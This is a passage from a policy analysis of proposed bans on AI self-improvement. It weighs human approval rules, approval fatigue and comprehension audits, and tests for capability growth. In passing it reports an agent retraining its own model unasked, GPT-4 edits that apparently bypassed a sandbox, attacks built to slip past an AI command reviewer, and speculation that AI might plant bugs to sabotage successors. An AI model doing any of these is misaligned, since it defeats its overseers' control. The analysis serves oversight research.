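Fibresolve has one purpose, to help diagnose a lung disease. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no first assessment that defines a purpose, so there is nothing to compare a later version with. An agent with access to a company's files might even start ranking job applicants when nobody had deployed it for that. The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk systems require a clear and unambiguous purpose, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains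 that if a provider markets a system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses, regulators will treat those uses as intended. A similar rule would work well for the shop's support assistant, whose job is to answer customers. It would restrain the coding agent less, because "writing software" includes writing the agent's own software. The approval would have to exclude that explicitly.

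A known test is harder to supply for a general-purpose agent. IMVARIA could check Fibresolve against diagnoses that surgical tissue supported in 94.7% of cases, but nobody has a set of correct answers for everything a general-purpose agent might do. The FDA faces this problem with generative AI, which produces text or images. It had authorised no generative AI device as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) describes a discussion paper the FDA published in August, which poses 26 questions about how to regulate such devices. The discussion paper cites two studies that describe generative AI as "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current rules, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA is considering a competence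 assessment loosely modelled on how the medical profession examines doctors, and has suggested that modified devices could repeat benchmark tests.

A ban could require a similar examination after every significant change. But *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not specify what evidence a manufacturer needs when an AI judge selected the change. The self-editing agent raises a similar difficulty, because it keeps whichever edits score best. If the examination reused the tasks used for that scoring, the agent would in effect have practised for it, so examiners would need tasks it had never seen.

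The lack of a single responsible company is the gap the law could most easily fill. IMVARIA is responsible for Fibresolve, but an agent may combine one company's model with another's scaffold, skills from a public collection and notes from its users. Under EU law, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. That rule works when a person or company makes the change, but is less clear when an agent edits itself. A ban could make the operator responsible for every change, whoever or whatever made it. Enforcement would still be difficult when somebody runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

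Requiring all three might lead many companies to stop their products from learning. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the burden of reassessment already often leads manufacturers in Europe to sell devices that do not change. It also cautions that change plans help only with changes a company can foresee. A company can foresee retraining a scanner on more scans, but listing in advance what an agent will learn from a year of varied work is much harder.

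## Is human approval the right dividing line?

Most of the proposed bans would permit an improvement that a person has authorised. This rule is easy to apply when an engineer retrains a fault detector and switches it on, but harder when an agent writes a change to itself, tests it and presents it to somebody who clicks "yes". Such a change is system-directed, because the AI system determined its content and timing, but it is also operator-approved, because a responsible person authorised it before it took effect. Drafters have to decide whether clicking "yes" is enough to make the change permissible.

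### Four decisions behind one change

"Approval" can refer to four decisions: choosing the goal of a change, choosing the change itself, checking it, and releasing it. The table shows who makes each decision in the four invented cases as they normally run.

| Case | Goal | Change | Check | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detector | Engineer | Engineer, who picks the pictures | Engineer | Engineer |
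| Support assistant | Engineers, who chose customers' ratings as the measure | Customers' ratings and a fixed training program | Nobody | Automatic job |
| Coding agent | Programmers, who set the tasks | The agent | Nobody, unless a programmer opens the files | The agent |
| Self-editing agent | Engineers, who chose the test tasks | The agent | Automatic test | The agent |

People chose the goal for all four systems, so a rule that required only that would permit them all. A rule that required a person to choose each change would forbid the coding agent and the self-editing agent, no matter how carefully someone checked their work.

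### What each text asks for

The Beijing red line from IDAIS requires "explicit human approval", which seems to mean permission to release a change. A person can give that permission without checking anything. The red line also requires assistance, which suggests that a person contributes to the change, but it does not specify how much. An engineer who writes half of an edit has plainly assisted, but someone who only pays for the computer probably has not, because otherwise requiring assistance would add nothing to requiring approval.

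For the "explicit human authorization" in the example rule of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, permission to release is enough.

Both texts regulate what a system is able to do, so telling an agent to ask first would not be enough if it could install an edit anyway. A company would need a technical barrier, such as making new versions run only with a digital key that the agent cannot access.

The "material autonomy" test in ControlAI's British draft requires a person to specify or approve the goals and methods of the research "in advance of each material stage of direction or design". It therefore covers choosing the goal and deciding what to change, but does not require anyone to check the result or approve its release.

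A careful company could still commit the offence by approving edits too late. Suppose an engineer reads every edit the self-editing agent produces and installs only the good ones. By then the agent has already designed and tested the edit. To avoid the offence, the engineer would have to approve the idea before the agent wrote the code. The Beijing and Global Call wordings would accept approval just before installation.

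### One approval or many

The next table compares two arrangements. In one, an engineer approves every change just before it takes effect, and a lock enforces this. In the other, the engineer gives standing approval at the start, such as "retrain every night on well-rated chats" or "edit yourself until your score stops rising".

| Case | Approval | Beijing red line | Global Call's example | British draft: automated research |
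|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detector | Every change | Permitted | Permitted | Not covered |
| Fault detector | Standing | Permitted | Permitted | Not covered |
| Support assistant | Every change | Permitted | Permitted | Not covered |
| Support assistant | Standing | Arguable, if the "system" includes the training job | Permitted | Not covered |
| Coding agent | Every change | Doubtful if a person only accepts the notes | Permitted | Not covered |
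| Coding agent | Standing | Probably forbidden if notes are part of the system | Probably permitted | Not covered |
| Self-editing agent | Every change | Doubtful, as nobody helps with the edits | Permitted | Covered if approval follows the design |
| Self-editing agent | Standing | Probably forbidden | Permitted if a general authorisation counts | Covered |

What the Global Call's rule forbids depends on how "explicit" is read. The instruction "improve yourself in any way you can" is explicit but not specific, and it would authorise every change. If it satisfied the rule, a company could comply by signing one blanket approval. A stricter reading would accept a standing approval only for changes that it describes, as the FDA's change control plans do. The support assistant would pass this test because its training method is fixed, but the self-editing agent would fail because nobody can describe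 its edits before it writes them. The stricter reading is better because under the looser one the rule would forbid almost nothing.

The British clause reaches a similar result by tying approval to stages of design. The support assistant's nightly job never enters a new stage, so one approval is enough. Each edit by the self-editing agent redesigns an AI system, so a general approval given at the start would soon stop covering its edits. However, the draft does not define "material stage", and a company could describe a month of edits as one stage.

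### Ten thousand notes a day

Approving every change can take an enormous amount of work. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 coding agents and each saves ten notes a day. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each note, the daily total is

10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours,

which would occupy more than ten full-time reviewers. Thirty seconds is long enough to spot a password, but not to find out whether a piece of advice about the company's database is true. At five minutes a note, the company would need more than 100 reviewers.

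Scaffold rewriting produces far fewer changes. AIDE² kept seven rewrites in its eight-day main run. A company could have an engineer spend a whole day reviewing each one, although the engineer might still not understand a complicated agent. Approving each change individually is therefore most practical for the self-editing agent, the case closest to the worry behind the bans, and least practical for saved notes, most of which matter very little.

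A company could instead check a sample. If 1% of the notes are bad and a reviewer reads 300 chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad note is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This takes two and a half hours. But if only one of the 10,000 notes is bad, the chance of reading it is 3%. Sampling is good at finding common faults but often misses rare ones, and a single rare fault can be enough to change an agent's behaviour. In the customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues, this happened after one undeserved refund.

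Batch approval lets a reviewer accept or reject a whole day's notes together. Anthropic's "Dreaming" feature makes this possible because it leaves the old memory store intact. Few people would read 10,000 notes even then, so most would probably rely on a model's summary, which might leave out the entry that mattered. The scientists in Beijing proposed a separate red line against systems that can consistently mislead their designers about whether they are crossing the other lines. A reviewer who approves notes from a summary would depend on the model that wrote it not crossing that line.

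The company could also require individual approval only for changes that reach beyond one team. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who leaves all of their own coding work to automatic checks but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams. Under a similar rule for memory, notes that one team uses would have standing approval, and a person would review notes that the whole company shares.

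### How well people catch faults

Whichever changes people review, they may miss problems. Claude Code used to ask its users for approval before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people refuse dangerous commands when asked for approval. A research vendor gave a coding task to 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

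Sampling looks much weaker at the overall recognition rate of 13.6%. If 1% of notes were bad, a reviewer who read 300 and recognised bad ones at that rate would find at least one about a third of the time, compared with 95% for a reviewer who recognised every bad note.

The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also defending a change to its product. Real users approve 97% of these requests, but that figure proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. They may reject a plan because they want something else, but the difference suggests that people consider a few large decisions more carefully than hundreds of small ones.

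Anthropic also had an AI reviewer judge the commands from the experiment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943. Even after Anthropic strengthened the AI reviewer, it missed 7% of the test attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had designed to get past it. A change to an agent's code may also be harder to judge than a command that deletes files.

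An AI reviewer's approval alone, however good the reviewer, would not satisfy any of the three texts. The British draft requires approval by a "natural person", and the other two require human permission. A person could authorise the AI reviewer to decide, but that would be another standing approval. If the reviewer also learned from use, somebody would have to approve the changes to the reviewer.

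Users often create standing approvals without being asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Some of these rules allowed any command, and others, such as permission to run any Python program, were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. If a ban required individual approval of every small change, users would probably take similar shortcuts.

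### The rubber stamp

An employee could simply approve whatever the AI proposed. This objection to *A Narrow Path* applies to any approval rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to run 80 rounds of edits. If an engineer had spent one minute approving each round, the run would have taken 80 minutes (0.4%) longer. With a lock in place, every round would have complied with the Global Call's example.

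A rule based on human approval might not change how large developers already work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. This definition of highly automated research therefore already includes human approval. Bodkin and colleagues also studied leading open-source AI projects and found that the volume of code had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They quote the Beijing red line and argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless.

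ControlAI's draft answers this objection in section 5, on dangerous skills, but not in section 6, on automated research, where the answer is needed. Section 5 treats a system as acting independently even when a person takes part, if that person's role is "nominal or perfunctory". Under section 6, the only test is whether a person specified or approved the work. A court could infer that the omission was deliberate and that perfunctory approval is enough. Parliament could add the same wording to section 6, but prosecutors would then have to prove that the person who approved the work had not properly considered it.

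Conversely, a change made without approval may be trivial, so approval is a poor guide to how much a change matters. When the coding agent records that a set of tests takes four minutes to run, nobody authorises the note, but it does no harm. Irregular's agent also had no approval when it replaced its own model, and that was a serious change. A rule based only on approval would treat both as violations, yet allow an approved rewrite that doubled an agent's success rate, even if the approver had barely reviewed it.

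Bodkin and colleagues propose to test whether the people in charge understand what they approve. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks one piece of work and asks those responsible to explain it without help from AI. Together they must thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, but they do not have to explain model behavior that no one in the industry can explain. If they fail, they must stop the work, and any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the failure. A team that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

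Such audits sample people's understanding instead of checking every change, so they could work even when there are too many changes to review individually. They suit a large developer better than a small team with a folder of notes. Between audits, a company could watch for warning signs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking, among other things, how human researchers spend their time and whether AI systems are increasing the need for oversight. If the number of approved changes rose tenfold while the hours spent on review stayed the same, approval would probably have become a formality.

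### What a signature still does

The best reply to the rubber-stamp objection is that approval is useful even when it adds little scrutiny, because it makes someone responsible for the change and creates a point at which somebody can stop it.

ControlAI's draft shows how a law might assign responsibility. When a court decides whether a person directed activities in the United Kingdom, it may consider who approved or funded them and who approved their technical objectives. Anyone who takes part in an offence can be guilty of it. To use the draft's defence, an individual must show, among other things, that they took all reasonable steps to avoid taking part. An engineer who had signed 500 changes without reading them would struggle to show this.

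That prospect may make people read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But responsibility can fall on the wrong person. A company that gives the job to a junior employee who would be dismissed for delaying a release has someone to blame without having made anyone more careful.

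Requiring human approval for each new version is useful when something starts to go wrong, because the company can halt the loop by withholding approval of the next one. Each approval also marks a version the company can restore. The British draft would let the Home Secretary issue a suspension notice ordering a company to stop an activity, and a company with an approval requirement in place could comply at once. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists a ban on systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control as a separate example. Shutting a system down limits further harm, whereas withholding approval can prevent a change from taking effect at all.

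Requiring human approval works only if the agent cannot bypass the mechanism that enforces it, and some of GPT-4's edits in the Self-Taught Optimizer experiment appeared to bypass the sandbox. A rule would therefore have to protect the enforcement mechanism as well as require approval.

### Would a capable system want to improve itself?

A rule against system-directed change assumes that capable systems would improve themselves if people let them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that most would have good reasons not to. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

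People fear that an AI system more capable than they are might pursue goals that conflict with theirs. The argument is that a system considering whether to build a better version of itself faces the same danger, because the better version might have different goals and the power to pursue them.

Copying the original's training target into the new version would not remove the danger, since systems often learn goals that only resemble the target. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for opening chests with keys. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so the system learned to collect every key. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

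Salib imagines a system trained to make paper clips that has come to value bending metal. An improved version might discover that casting metal is faster and start to value casting instead. The new version would make more paper clips, but the original would regard it as a failure. The same could happen if the original retrained its own weights. The original could not directly transfer its real goals, because nobody yet knows how to read them from the weights.

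Whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version so that it keeps the original's goals. Salib expects the easiest to come first. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. A system that developed in this order would recognise the danger before it could improve itself, and would then wait until it had solved alignment. If alignment came first, that would suggest it was easier than expected, and people would probably solve it soon too. Salib therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly human-level ability, at least if the choice were left to AI systems.

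Present systems show little sign of such caution. Agents have rewritten their own code and weights when researchers told them to, and Irregular's agent retrained its model when nobody had asked. Salib could reply that these systems had no lasting goals to protect. That may be true, but then the argument gives no reason to expect them to refrain from modifying themselves. A cautious system could also improve a great deal without taking the risk Salib describes. It could add a tool or a note without changing its weights, test the result and restore a backup if necessary. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively low-risk improvement.

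If Salib is right about more capable systems, a ban on system-directed change would mostly forbid changes those systems would avoid anyway. The danger would come from people, and Salib warns that developers might push AI to superhuman levels themselves, or use narrow tools with no awareness of their own goals to improve other systems. A rule that exempted any change a person approved could permit both.

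Salib also suggests that AI systems might try to prevent their successors from being built, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to research code. Anyone who approved that code without understanding it would be unlikely to notice the bugs.

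## Can a test separate routine adaptation from capability growth?

An approval record shows who approved a change, but not how much the change did. Drafters who want deployed systems to keep learning without becoming much more capable need to examine the change itself. They could ask where in the system it was made, how much computing power it used, how much more the system can do afterwards, how many kinds of task benefit, how many users or copies receive it, or whether it makes the system better at improving itself. A useful test should let an engineer retrain the fault detector but flag the self-editing agent once its edits have doubled its success rate. The support assistant and the coding agent are harder to judge, because the right answer depends on what they have learned.

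### Where the change sits

A storage test counts a change as growth if it alters the model's weights and as routine if it alters only notes, prompts or code. By this test, the fault detector and the support assistant would be growing while the coding agent and the self-editing agent would not, which is nearly the opposite of what a ban needs.

A developer could comply by keeping new skills in files rather than in weights. Skills also move between files and weights during normal development, so the same skill could count as routine one year and as growth the next. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that recent training has taught models to handle tasks that scaffolds used to handle, such as recovering from a failed step or deciding when a result is good enough. But in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models trained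 to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size never fully matched it, although larger models could narrow or close the gap.

The test is at least easy to run for an inspector who has the model file. The inspector computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any weight does, and compares it with the fingerprint of the released version. An inspector without the file can see only the model's answers.

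### How much computing power it used

A computing test would count a change as growth if the total computation spent on changing the system, including that change, exceeded a set threshold. Using the total would prevent a company from staying under the threshold by splitting a large training run into many small ones, which MIRI's draft treaty seems to allow. But at the thresholds in current proposals and guidelines, changes to all four systems would still count as routine for months or years, and the self-editing agent does no training.

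The deeper problem is that changes requiring little computation can have large effects. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving finished models and found that the extra training typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new AI laws were based on the assumption that more capable AI would come from ever larger training runs. Outsiders have misjudged the computation used even for new models. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated.

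Large amounts of computation are relatively easy to observe. Under ControlAI's British draft, designated suppliers of AI computing would keep a register of their customers, recording how much computing each one received and, if known, what it was for. Any supplier that suspected an offence would have to report it. But somebody who spends a few hours editing a model on their own graphics chip would not appear in any register.

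### How much more the system can do

The most direct test compares the new version with a fixed baseline, the version first assessed. The change counts as growth if the improvement exceeds a permitted margin by more than chance can explain. The tester should give both versions the same facts, so that knowledge of one user or site does not count as growth. For example, if the old coding agent does as well as the new one once it has the new one's notes about the team's database, the new agent's advantage came from those notes rather than from greater capability.

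The fault detector cannot read notes, so its tester would use pictures of a product that neither version had seen. The detector would probably show no gain. The support assistant and the coding agent might or might not show one, and the self-editing agent would show growth whenever its edits succeeded.

#### "Material" improvement

Under the rules on precautions in ControlAI's draft, experts would judge whether a gain in a dangerous skill is a meaningful increase, given the evidence reasonably available at the time. The Home Secretary could set thresholds for test scores, but a score above the threshold would be evidence of a material improvement, not conclusive proof.

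Unlike a fixed threshold, an expert can discount a lucky result or notice that a company chose a test on which its system could hardly improve. But relying on experts creates uncertainty, because two experts might disagree and a company that updates its model every night cannot consult one each time.

The definition also sets no baseline for comparison. If the expert compares each nightly version with the one before, almost no update will look meaningful. The draft's presumption of risk may avoid this problem, because it applies when a person's "activities" have resulted in a material improvement, and a court could treat a year of updates as one set of activities.

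#### Many small steps

Suppose that the support assistant answers 60% of the questions on a 500-question test correctly, and that every nightly update adds 0.3 percentage points. If the tester draws new questions for each run, the difference between two runs has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500) ≈ 3.1 points.

By the usual standard, a tester can rule out chance only if a difference is at least about twice its standard error, which makes the threshold here 6.1 points. A gain of 0.3 points is therefore too small for this test to detect. The tester would need about 205,000 questions to detect it even half the time in a single comparison.

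After 21 updates the gains total 6.3 points, which is just enough to detect. A tester who compared each version only with the one before would have seen 21 insignificant differences and concluded that nothing had happened. Only a comparison with the fixed baseline shows the growth, and after 21 updates a single comparison has little better than an even chance of detecting it. The chance reaches 80% after about 29 updates.

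A paired test does better. Both versions answer the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions no longer adds noise, and only the questions on which the versions differ matter. If the new version gains b correct answers and loses c, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(b + c) ÷ n

where n is the number of questions. If 25 of the 500 results change, this is 1.0 point, and the growth becomes detectable after seven updates. The advantage shrinks as the versions drift apart and more of their answers differ.

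Pairing helps more when the two versions tend to succeed on the same questions. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models on 642 programming tasks, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. Removing that much variation would reduce the standard error in the example from 3.1 points to 2.6. Two successive versions of one assistant should have more similar results than three different models, so the benefit would probably be larger.

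Real tests are noisier than these calculations suggest. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found five cases in which developers had submitted the same combination of model and scaffold to a 500-task version of SWE-bench more than once. The results differed by a median of 5.4 points. In one case, three submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks because the scaffold had changed between submissions. To measure the effect of an update, a tester has to keep everything else the same.

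#### The scaffold inside the score

A test score measures a model and its scaffold together. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a preregistered study, tested five models with three scaffolds each on tasks that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points more with its best scaffold than with its worst. That gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if they count as failures. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points.

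Other studies also found that the choice of scaffold had large effects. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found a median difference of 15.6 points between the best and worst scaffolds for models that had results with at least two. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

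In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by contrast, the choice among three scaffolds explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, and the choice of model 2.7%. These percentages understate the differences, because whether a single attempt succeeds is mostly unpredictable. If about half the attempts succeeded, they correspond to typical differences in success rate of about 3 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 between models. The scaffold mainly affected cost. For example, the model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another. All three scaffolds were established general-purpose designs, which may be why they performed so similarly.

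Scaffolds may matter less as models improve, but it is too early to assume that their effect will disappear. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found a range of 20 points between scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Starace had predicted the same pattern but did not find it. On the harder tasks, the most capable of the three Claude models gained the most from structured scaffolds.

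A baseline must therefore specify the scaffold as well as the model. Otherwise a company could hide a gain by testing the new version in a weak scaffold. It could also hide one by using an easy test on which the old version already scored 98%, or by quietly making each approved version the new baseline. Under the British draft, an inspector could run the tests while the company was forbidden to watch, record them or keep the questions, which would help stop it from preparing its system for those specific tests.

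#### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation C.
2. Add the improvement, such as a tool or a scaffold, and measure performance again.
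3. Estimate C′, the amount of training computation that would have produced the higher performance without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one example, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model trained to spot errors chose among them. The pair outperformed a model with 175 billion weights that had taken 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 26-fold.

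The table gives some of Davidson and colleagues' estimates. The running cost is a multiple of the cost without the improvement.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Training a model to browse the web | More than 13 on questions | 0.01% | 1 |
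| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on programming | None | 80 |

These estimates are now dated, and they were always rough because the team relied on other researchers' published results. The unit also works much better on some tests than on others. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, a simple formula gave a gain of 6 on one mathematics test and 1,200,000 on another. The team considered some of its results implausibly high.

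Compute-equivalent gain is useful for a ban mainly because it puts scaffolds and training on one scale. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²³ operations, below the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty. A scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would make the model perform, on the relevant tasks, like one trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the limit.

In a more recent experiment, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that scored 48.8% without one. Every system raised the score substantially, and the study concluded that a good scaffold can sometimes raise it more than switching to the stronger GPT-5.4. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a broad index of capabilities to estimate how much of the progress between models came from more computation and how much from better software.

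#### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a different measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI's models have gone from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Developers would promise not to go below a common limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, but Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's leaders called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, according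 to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data but pointed out that the measure describes a model before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Faisal's report gives the figures behind this objection, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

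| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 could do far more.

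The measure is even less suited to systems that change after release. The formula includes the model's probabilities but not its tools, saved notes or program code. When the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its scaffold and went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, its model's perplexity stayed the same. The coding agent could fill its folder for years without changing the measure. The support assistant's nightly training alters its weights, but only after the stage that the limit covers. The measure doesn't apply to the fault detector, which doesn't predict text.

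In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe how a company could cheat such a limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, since it would give zero probability to some of the text, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then improve very quickly once the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as one part of a slowdown, although they prefer other measures.

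A rule based on perplexity could slow the development of new base models, but Pachocki himself named progress outside pre-training as a weakness and wanted other measurements alongside it. Perplexity cannot separate routine adaptation from capability growth in a released product. Kaplan's alternative would be more useful here because it combines a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

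### How many kinds of task benefit

A test of breadth counts a change as growth if it improves performance on tasks unlike those the system learned from. A tester could divide the gain on unfamiliar tasks by the gain on familiar ones. The ratio would be about 0 if the system had gained only knowledge specific to the familiar tasks, and about 1 if the improvement were fully general.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's work on SWE-bench raised its score by 30 points there and by nearly 15 on Polyglot, so the ratio of the second gain to the first was about 0.5. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 27 points on Polyglot but none on SWE-bench Pro, a ratio of about zero. These ratios are only a rough guide because points on different tests are not equivalent.

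The fault detector would score close to zero. So would the support assistant if it had learned only about deliveries, but learning to persuade hesitant customers might also make it better at manipulation. The British draft addresses this possibility by requiring its rules on precautions to cover capabilities that are not dangerous themselves but are reasonably likely to produce gains in a dangerous skill. The coding agent's score would depend on the notes in its folder.

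Breadth is a poor guide to danger, because a narrow skill can be very harmful. Davidson and colleagues give the example of connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals. A company that chooses the "unfamiliar" tasks can also easily manipulate the measure by choosing ones at which the model was never going to improve.

An average over many tests can make a narrow gain look broad. *PostTrainBench* (2026) had agents carry out the later stages of training on other models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised performance at calling software functions from 1.5% to 75.9%, and this gain dominated the overall score. On difficult science questions, almost all the agent-trained models did worse than random guessing. An inspector would need the separate results to see that the gain was narrow.

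### How far the change spreads

Under a test of spread, a change counts as growth if it reaches more than one customer, team or copy of the system. The support assistant's changes would count as growth every morning. Changes to the fault detector and the coding agent would not, as long as each served one factory or one team. Changes to a self-editing agent that improved only its own copy would not count either, however much better it became.

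The test therefore measures how many people a change affects, not whether it made the system more capable. It would still help a regulator decide which changes to examine first, because a faulty lesson that reaches a million customers overnight is more urgent than one stored in a single folder.

A company could avoid the test by giving each customer a separate copy of the assistant and installing the same update in every copy. It could also publish a skill or scaffold and leave users to install it. A published skill or scaffold may also spread to other companies' models. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an automatically evolved scaffold that worked across four model families. An inspector could trace official releases through version records and public downloads, but not files that people share privately.

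### Whether improvement compounds

The original worry was about systems that become better at making the next improvement. To test for this, give the baseline v₀ and a later version vₜ the same budget B, and ask each to improve the same standard system s. If I is the gain that each achieves, the compounding ratio is

k = I(vₜ, s, B) ÷ I(v₀, s, B)

A ratio of 1 means that the changes did not make the system better at improving systems. If the ratio is above 1, they did, and they count as growth.

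A ratio above 1 does not guarantee ever larger gains, because good improvements may become harder to find. Suppose each round multiplies the system's skill at improvement by k, and multiplies the gain that a given level of skill produces by d. Each gain is then k × d times the previous one. With k = 1.1, the gains shrink if d is 0.7 and grow if d is 0.95. A percentage score cannot keep rising by larger amounts for long because it stops at 100, so the tester would need a measure with no ceiling, such as compute-equivalent gain.

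Neither the fault detector nor the support assistant can improve another system. With no gains to compare, the ratio is undefined, and their changes count as routine. The coding agent's ratio might rise slightly if it saved advice on how to write better notes. The self-editing agent could score well above 1, but the evidence is limited. The full Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench, compared with 19 when the original agent made every edit. This suggests a ratio of about 1.6, but each figure comes from a single run. AIDE²'s results were inconclusive on this point.

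Repeating such comparisons at regular intervals would give better data. *PostTrainBench* could supply the standard task, since it already measures how well an agent improves other models. A company would also need to record every change, including which version proposed it, the resources it used and its gain over the fixed baseline.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators working inside the company would check the figures. A rising share of research done by AI would not be enough to show compounding, because AI might be taking over routine work while progress continued at the same pace. The evidence would be stronger if each unit of computing power and staff time produced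 larger gains as AI took over more of the work.

A developer could evade this test by separating the improver from the system being improved. Suppose a separate, fixed program edited the agent, and every month an engineer replaced that program with the latest version of the agent. Each month's loop would have a ratio of 1, even though the improvements compounded from month to month. To detect this, the inspector would have to test versions from different months.

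### Comparing the tests

The table shows how each test would classify the four systems in normal use.

| Test | Fault detector | Support assistant | Coding agent | Self-editing agent | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Growth | Growth | Routine | Routine | The model file |
| Computing power | Routine | Routine | Routine | Routine | Computing records |
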